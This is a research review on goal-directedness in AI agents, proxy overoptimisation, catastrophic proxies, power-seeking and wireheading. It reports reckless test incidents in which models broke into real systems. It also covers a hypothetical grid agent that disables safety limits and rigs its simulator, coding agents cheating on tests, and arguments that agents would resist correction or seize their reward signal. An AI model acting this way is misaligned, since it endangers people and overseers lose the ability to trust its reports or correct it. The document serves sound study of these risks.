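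Their search for goals inside networks is less convincing. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But many different sets of weights can perform the same task, so a network's internal activity while it runs may still carry information about its goal.

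### A map and a goal inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights, to reach a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with walls in the way. The model could see the whole grid, so the researchers could compare each move with the best one available.

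About 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids, and about 79% were on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the problem and not to superficial features. When a locked door blocked the way, the model completed the intermediate goal of fetching the key and reached the final goal in every run.

Even when there was no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit from training was competing with the goal in the prompt.

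The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, with about 70% of squares correct. Their best guess of the goal's position was off by less than two steps on average. About 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate.

Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. The figure probably overstates how many, because a slightly wrong map will make some bad moves look good by chance, since two of the four directions on an open grid often lead towards the goal.

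Researchers used other probes to predict the model's next ten moves before it made any of them. A probe identified the first move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned in writing, compared with 42% before. But longer plans were easier to predict before the reasoning than after it. A probe got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

### Whether models use the plans that probes find

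A probe can find information that a model never uses. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by editing its internal activity. This worked only when they edited every layer at once, so they leave open whether the model's map and plans cause its behaviour.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides causal evidence of short plans in text. Hanna and Ameisen count something as a plan only if the model's internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words that come before. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant".

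A study of Qwen3 models of different sizes found features, or patterns of internal activity, that represented the word after "a" or "an" before the model had written either. Suppressing these features made "an" less likely where the model had correctly chosen it, and strengthening them made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong. Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably completed sentences that required this choice, but the 4 and 8 billion parameter models had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

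Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to follow a line ending in "grab it" with a rhyming line. The model represented "rabbit" in advance, and when researchers altered that representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. The Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but did little to prepare for it.

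*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes can mislead by detecting information that a model does not use. In large models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, a probe at the end of a couplet's first line could read information about the coming rhyme. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the internal state at the line break with the state from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this switched up to 63% of completions to the new rhyme. It had almost no effect in the other models, because they kept relying on the last word of the first line.

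Choosing a word in advance is also much simpler than searching through possible actions for one that serves an objective, as a learned optimiser does. Ma and Rui mention stronger evidence from other researchers, who found learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. These studies show that training can produce planning that nobody programmed, but not that a language model has one lasting objective that its plans serve.

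### Consistent answers about preferences

If models did have a lasting objective, their preferences should fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers. The function gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

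Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and spreads of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 92% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

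Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems, some of them alarming. By their calculations, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the models had to choose one option or the other. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) uses rating scales to repeat the comparison of countries. It finds a ranking when the scale has no neutral answer, but much more even scores when it has one. Forcing the models to choose may therefore have hidden preferential gaps of the kind Thornley describes.

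Later studies found that consistency depends on the type of question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models make almost perfectly transitive choices between investments described by their average return and risk. But in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to put numbers on another person's preferences. If a model says that someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, it should also say that the person would want £10 to exchange the lamp for the clock. The answers often broke such rules, and no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. This shows a limit on how well models describe other people's preferences, but it does not show that the models themselves pursue inconsistent goals.

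For safety, it matters more whether models act on the preferences they state. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the survey with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted about 94% of the choices held out from the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome a win would fund.

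Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models did no better work when it could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Yet when the researchers urged the models to do well, their entries won 76.8% of the time, so the models had been capable of better work.

The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, but they didn't ignore the stakes entirely, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so training may explain the difference.

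A similar mismatch appears in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict what they would do in the last round of a game, when they no longer needed to think ahead. The most consistent errors were in predicting how much money the models would end up with.

A consistent ranking is therefore poor evidence that a model is a strong optimiser. It shows that the model answers similar questions in similar ways, but the model can do that without using the ranking to decide how hard to work. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, which may behave differently.

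### Goals that models choose for themselves

In most tests, someone gives the agent its goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose their own, and compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe, which contained two or four ingredients in a fixed order. A surprise test at the end covered all six recipes.

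People typically explored, learned several recipes and then practised them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it. These two models succeeded more often than people while they could choose their own potions, but did worse on the surprise test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, though it improved when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. It explored much as people did and scored almost perfectly on the final test of the six recipes.

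Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as a sign of reward hacking, which seems too strong. Players had no reason to expect a test, and someone who only wanted to brew potions successfully would sensibly repeat a known recipe. The result shows that these models usually settled for an easy goal when nobody gave them a harder one, but not that they would pursue an assigned goal weakly.

### What long tasks show

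Long tasks test persistence directly. In October 2025, Mazeika and a different group of colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

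That is more than a sixteenfold rise in finished projects, but it may reflect a smaller change in reliability. Suppose a project takes 500 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A success rate of 2.5% then means about one such mistake every 136 steps, and 41.3% means about one every 565. A fourfold fall in uncorrected mistakes would be enough to explain the rise, whatever the number of steps. But some of the rise must come from new skills, since an agent that can't edit video will fail a video project however persistent it is.

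Progress also seems to be speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

These results are the best evidence that current agents can steer strongly towards a goal over many steps, and they count against the idea that inconsistency will keep agents from finishing long projects. But in each case a client or tester supplied the goal. Finishing many projects for different clients shows that an agent can be given new goals, but not that it has a goal of its own.

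### Models that pursued test tasks into real systems

An AI agent can cause harm just by pursuing the goal it was assigned. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

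Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

The models were falsely told that they were in a simulation, which partly excuses their behaviour, since an agent that sincerely believes this has no reason to worry about harming anyone. But they had evidence that they were not in a simulation and gave it too little weight.

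In these incidents, the models showed considerable strength and persistence by getting into systems whose owners had not given them access. They were doing what the testers had asked, though in a place where the testers didn't want it done, so the incidents don't suggest a hidden goal. We also can't estimate from four known cases how often such behaviour occurs.

Everitt and colleagues' measure compares an agent's results only with the stated goal, so it would not have counted any of this against the models. An agent that ignores every other consideration could score 1. Everitt and colleagues recognise this danger and note that many ethical principles require an agent to hold back. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

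## How a wrong objective does more harm as optimisation gets stronger

Suppose a courier firm starts paying its drivers for each parcel they mark as delivered. At first customers will probably benefit, because drivers waste less time between stops. If the firm keeps raising the bonus, some drivers will start throwing parcels over hedges. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern described the general pattern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is now the usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart.

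AI safety depends partly on how much a proxy objective can be optimised before results get worse, and on how bad they can become after that. Experiments on language models can locate the turning point fairly well. Conclusions about the worst possible outcomes come from theory, and depend much more on its assumptions.

### The overoptimisation curve

Chatbot developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise the chatbot for the reward model's score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the true objective. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers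 then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to copy its judgements.

As the researchers optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

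d(a − b·d).

For reinforcement learning it followed

d(a − b·log d).

The base policy's score is set to zero. A larger *a* means faster initial gains, and a larger *b* means the proxy's errors reduce those gains sooner. Both constants depend on the proxy and the method.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which requires picking the best of about 147 answers. The gain is gone by d = 4, or 16 nats, which would require picking the best of about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

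Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still fitted. Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold scores. In these experiments, the damage depended more on how hard the researchers optimised than on the size of the language model they started with. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

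KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, though, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or loss. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the experiments measure how one model's scores depart from another's.

### Why rare, very large errors are worse

Many errors in a proxy never cause the true score to fall as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score 2 points above average, and one that scores 8 points above has an expected true score 4 points above. The optimiser gets only half the improvement shown by the proxy, but stronger optimisation doesn't lower the expected true score. As Gao and colleagues point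 out, the fall they observed must therefore have had some other cause.

One possible cause is rare but very large errors. Suppose one route in 1,000 on the courier software's map has a mistyped distance that makes it look faster than it is, sometimes by minutes and sometimes by days. If the software picks the best of 10 random routes, there is only a 1% chance that any of them has a typo, so it usually picks a good route. If it picks from 10,000, the route that looks fastest will almost always be the one with the largest typo, and its real driving time will be no better than average, so the extra search removes the whole benefit of choosing among routes.

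Statisticians call an error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether further optimisation is merely useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form). They estimate that if the errors are normally distributed, a proxy whose correlation with the true goal is 0.99 would remain informative until someone selected the top one in 50 billion. With a thick enough tail, selecting fewer than the top 14% using the same proxy may already be counterproductive. In that case, selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

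Heavy tails also weaken the usual penalty on KL divergence from the base policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying as close to the base policy as one likes. Suppose the base policy's answers score above x with probability 1/x², so that one in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that gives such an answer once in 100,000 tries raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. If those scores are due to errors, the answers are no better than before. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit.

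Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for the highest-scoring strings of text. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from its base policy, and it would gain only about 0.02 points of reward. This is reassuring about those two models, which are small and old by now. But the guarantee for light tails also requires the errors to be independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't.

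If the error depends on the true value, the result can be worse than a return to the average. If the map's largest typos are all on farm tracks, harder search leads the van onto the slowest roads. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which larger errors go with lower true value, so raising the proxy drives the true value towards zero. In that example, an error with a lighter tail does more harm, the reverse of the usual rule. Predicting how much damage optimisation will do therefore requires knowing where large errors occur as well as how often.

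### Newer measurements

Later studies found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n increased, for several reward models. The true objective here is the right answer, so the fall isn't an artefact of using one model to score another.

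Researchers disagree about how general the pattern is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among finished answers. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that the same analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, depending on the conditions. A proxy that scores every answer 10 points too high still ranks them all correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

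Distance from the base policy doesn't reliably show whether a policy is exploiting the objective either, because an exploit may lie very close to ordinary behaviour. In one production system that Wahi describes, a prompt change raised the pass rate on one of an AI judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by introducing vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The system was meant to identify defects, but it did so no more precisely than before.

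*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition for stronger optimisation to spread a flaw: the flaw must be more common among the base policy's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and flattery adds one point to an answer's score but makes no other difference. Under the exponential formula that Cross and colleagues use for an optimiser of power k, 40% of answers will be flattering when k is 1 and 83% when k is 3, even if none of the answers is new or strange.

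The most recent measurements concern how much data a proxy needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

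where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The limit on data comes from simple counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nobody can do better than pick the best answer they have information about. If p is 1 and M is 1,000, the bound stops rising at K = 7.6 nats. Moving further from the base policy offers no more benefit, but it can still do harm by following the proxy's mistakes.

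To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, but the score clearly did not grow in proportion to M or to its square root. Improving a proxy therefore takes far more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), a developer with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion to double it.

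### Why competence can be more dangerous than incompetence

The worst result in any of these experiments was a bad answer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimising a wrong objective would lead to a catastrophe. In their model, a designer's true preferences give every outcome a reward between −1 and 1, but these preferences are too complicated to write down, so the agent receives a proxy. The agent learns how its environment works and carries out the policy that maximises the expected proxy reward.

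Marklund and colleagues compare two ways of acting in ignorance. In one, the agent knows nothing about the environment or what the designer wants, like a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In the other, the agent understands the environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary objective. A superintelligent robot would then do everything in its power to bring about an arbitrary state of the world, and almost no such state would suit people. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two outcomes.

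Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would rarely, if ever, write a change that its colleagues accepted. Suppose instead that it is highly competent, and its proxy rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Only a capable agent could make these changes, which put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

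### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Theorem 1 in the same paper gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy must contain. Let V be the safety threshold. Let v be the baseline term, which is the average true reward from maximising the best arbitrary objective, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Let p be the attainability, the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The proxy must then contain at least

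(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

bits. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the expression in square brackets comes to 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the total is about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case explains the multiplication. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into a million groups, 1% of the outcomes in each group are safe, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, but the agent will find out and choose the outcome in that group that scores highest on the proxy. So the highest-scoring outcome in every group must have a good chance of being safe. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% takes 2.33 bits per group.

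An amount of 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. But a yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so a designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, about eight times as many as Aouad and colleagues used. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. The bits could also come from text that people have already written, which contains a great deal of information about what they want.

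The theorem is alarming only if the real numbers are much more extreme, and Marklund and colleagues believe they are. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of them. These are rough guesses, and the bound is very sensitive to attainability. Reducing v from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the bound only from 2.3 million to 5.6 million bits, but making outcomes a thousand times less attainable raises it to 2.3 billion.

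Theorem 1 also assumes that each outcome's reward is independent of every other's, so knowing that one blackout is terrible wouldn't help predict whether the next one is. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group.

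Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps very little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If each group is either wholly attainable or wholly unattainable, the bound doesn't change. But if each group contains 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others, the agent can reach a given group with a probability of about one in a thousand. The bound then drops to about 2,300 bits. The real case presumably lies between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

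### Goldilocks' Law

Theorem 3 is more encouraging. Marklund and colleagues call it Goldilocks' Law, because the amount of optimisation has to be just right. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that would look best to someone who knew nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It then shifts towards policies with a higher proxy reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If some of the starting policies may turn out better than others, then for any positive limit on the information a proxy contains, however small, some proxy within that limit gives a better average result than the starting point when optimised by the right amount.

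This resembles the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, in which some optimisation beats none and too much is harmful. But Theorem 3 only proves that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist. It doesn't show how far a designer should optimise a proxy they already have, or whether optimising it would help at all. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold score. A developer who could measure only the proxy would see it keep rising steadily after the results began to get worse.

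### How much depends on the assumptions

The results of the first two theorems depend mostly on the independence assumption, but human preferences have a great deal of structure. The short instruction "Don't do anything that the engineers would want to undo" rules out an enormous range of disasters. An agent that understood it as people do would need far fewer bits than one that had to learn about each disaster separately. The difficulty is making the agent's objective match that understanding, which the theorems don't address.

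They also assume that the designer's preferences are independent of what can be achieved in the world. This excludes a useful source of evidence, since people have spent thousands of years arranging the world to suit themselves. An agent could learn a lot about what people want from the fact that grids have safety limits.

Marklund and colleagues also say that their theory covers only objectives specified before the agent learns about the environment, and they list continuous learning of preferences as a possible remedy. A designer who watches the agent at work can correct the agent, and an agent that is unsure can ask. But this remedy would require the agent to accept corrections, and by Omohundro's argument, an agent already pursuing a fixed objective would have a reason to resist them.

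Current systems aren't exact maximisers, and an agent that finds only fairly good plans may never discover the disastrous ones. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model's parameters, so a deployed model may not be explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether such models are safe. The assumption of exact maximisation will become more realistic if agents keep getting better at long tasks.

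The theorems concern objectives based on outcomes, which the paper calls consequentialist. A developer can instead judge the agent's actions, for example by training it to imitate people or by penalising any edit to the simulator. The theorems then don't apply, but the developer gives up some of the benefit, because people can't judge the steps towards a cure for cancer if they don't know what those steps are. In practice a developer might reward the result and forbid certain methods, and the theorems don't establish how well such a mixture would work.

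### Proxies that pass a strict test

Cross and colleagues suppose instead that researchers can guarantee that an agent's values resemble human ones. They call a proxy catastrophic if, as optimisation grows without limit, the expected human value falls to the lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation. A partly catastrophic proxy brings it down to some other low level. They look for catastrophic proxies in three frameworks.

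The first is a world with a finite number of states, where the guarantee limits the share of states on which the agent and humans disagree. If humans regard no state as perfect, a single disagreement can be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the paper's example, software controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. The software's values match people's for the first three settings, but it gives the crash a value of 1.

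How much this matters depends on how hard the software optimises. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of choosing the setting that causes a crash and a 33% chance of choosing each of the others, then optimises with power k using the exponential formula.

| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

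Moderate optimisation improves the average, even though it makes crashes almost seven times as likely. An operator who looked only at the average would conclude that the software was working well and should be made stronger. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, and a test would have to rule out an error in each one. The requirement is looser if people regard many states as perfect, because the agent must then be wrong about all of those too.

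In the second framework, states vary continuously, and the agent's value function may differ from the human one by more than a small tolerance in only a small share of them. However strict these limits are, some proxy that meets them is catastrophic. One example is the human value function with a very thin spike added at the worst possible state. The spike is too narrow to break the limits, but a strong enough optimiser will end up at that state.

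The third framework is less artificial. The agent cares about everything that humans care about, but trades these things off at different rates. A restaurant's software might value both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. Suppose its budget buys 10 units, and the owners value a unit of satisfaction twice as much as a unit of meals, while the software values a unit of meals twice as much as a unit of satisfaction. The software spends everything on meals, and the owners get 10 points of value when they could have had 20. If each extra unit of either kind became harder to produce, the software would provide some of both. For example, if a quarter circle bounded the possible combinations of meals and satisfaction, the owners would get 80% of the best possible value. Cross and colleagues prove that a partly catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when people place a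 low value on some state in which nothing can be improved without making something else worse.

All three results show that bad proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. The researchers acknowledge this, and describe the thin spike as not particularly natural. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, which should make isolated spikes rare. But a wrong exchange rate between two good things seems an easy mistake to make, though it usually does less harm.

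### When pursuing a goal means seeking power

A wrong objective might do harm in a more predictable way. If Omohundro is right that agents will protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals, agents with very different goals might all try to gain power over people. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this idea on an agent that maximises expected utility. Because the agent's goals are unknown, he draws its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome over another.

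He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can make more or less probable. If one situation offers every option that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. Survival is an example, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, which is the only option a destroyed agent has. If the extra options extend the range in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly might, the agent is certain to choose them.

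Real choices are seldom so simple, because gaining some options usually means losing others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes will choose the first situation, where it is certain to get one of them, because the second gives it only a 4/5 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, where its chance is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Ranking either situation as more powerful would therefore fail to predict one of these choices.

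The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that power could not do better by its own standards in any other situation. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless seeking it has serious downsides for them or they can already expect to get most of what they want. In a world with many powerful rivals, where no agent can hope to dominate, the argument is much less useful for predicting what agents will do.

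A weak optimiser with a wrong objective has little chance of gaining near-absolute power and so little reason to try, while a very strong one might have both the motive and the means. But developers don't pick goals at random, and Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. An agent could also strongly dislike seeking power. His result supports one step in the argument for catastrophe, but he leaves open how difficult it will be to give agents the right goals.

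### Whether developers can patch the flaws

One objection to this theory is that reward hacking has rarely done serious harm. For example, an agent exploits a bug in a physics engine, its developers fix the bug, and the next version works as intended. Marklund and colleagues agree that most published examples are benign and that designers can typically patch any particular failure once they have identified it.

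Some evidence also suggests that more capable models hack less. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long tasks with visible tests, then checked their work with hidden ones. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests. The stronger models seem to have been better at working out what the specification was for. However, even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The study also used scores on a test of general knowledge as a rough measure of strength, and developers haven't necessarily optimised a more knowledgeable model harder against the tests.

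*Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. On difficult programming problems, the models had cheated in 10% to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. This share was lower than on easier problems, probably because the difficult problems were also harder to cheat on. If so, difficulty offers little protection against models that are better at cheating.

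*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), is more pessimistic about patches. It collects evidence that a model trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can learn a more general habit of satisfying its evaluator separately from doing the task. This habit can spread to deception in other settings and sometimes survives later safety training. A developer who removes one shortcut may therefore leave the habit in place. Fixing the evaluator also changes what the model learns to exploit next, and the model and evaluator can end up sharing blind spots.

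Patching works well when failures are easy to notice and easy to recover from, as nearly all of them have been so far. The railway can add a rule against one bad setting after a near miss, but with 20 switches there may be many other bad settings, and a stronger optimiser is better at finding them. Patching is harder for the electricity grid because the agent has altered the simulator that the grid's operators would have used to notice the problem, so they may learn about it only when the power fails.

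## Whether a strong optimiser would seize its own reward signal

The grid agent altered a simulator that graded its work. An agent with enough control over its own machinery could go further and set its reward signal directly, which is called wireheading. Some researchers argue that any agent that maximises its reward signal would do this as soon as it could. Others argue that a capable agent would refuse if its goal concerned the world, because raising the signal would not advance that goal.

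The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s, in which James Olds and Peter Milner put an electrode into a rat's brain and let the rat switch on the current with a lever. Roman Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) that the rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and ignored food, water, sleep and sex until they died. A machine that wireheads behaves like an addict but still succeeds as an optimiser, because it scores extremely well on an objective that no longer reflects what its designers want. The addiction-like behaviour in studies of Snake and gambling comes instead from faulty learning and choice.

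Yampolskiy uses the term "counterfeit utility" for rewards that someone obtains without doing what the reward is for. A forger prints money instead of making something people would pay for, and a student hacks into the school's computer instead of studying. One of the few early cases in a machine came from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s that could rewrite its own rules. One rule searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which greatly raised its own rating. On many mornings, Lenat also found that Eurisko had begun to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and had then avoided errors by doing nothing all night.

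### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised the problem in 2011. In their paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a device called a delusion box sits between the agent and the world. With each ordinary action, the agent also sends the box a short program, which at first changes nothing but can alter anything the world sends back before the agent receives it.

The paper considers four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but have different goals:

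- A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal quickly, but judges success by what it observes. It shows itself the observations that signify success whenever this is quicker than succeeding.
- A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation, so it feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict.
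- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to learn as much as possible. It has no lasting use for the box, which would hide the part of the world it knows least about.

The reward-seeking agent can prefer the box without being certain that it works. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box working, and let r be the average reward for honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p. Honest work is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes that it earns the full reward if the box doesn't work. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9. An agent can become this confident by exploring its surroundings.

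Ring and Orseau describe these as arguments rather than full proofs. They also point out that, unlike a human drug user, the reward-seeking agent can still see the world clearly and reason about it, because it only has to fake its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up their accurate view of the world.

*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, concludes that wireheading is almost by definition the most rational course for an agent that wants to maximise reward. That is correct, but it leaves open whether developers will build such agents. They might hope to use rewards only to teach an agent to care about something else.

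### Why rewards may fail to teach the intended goal

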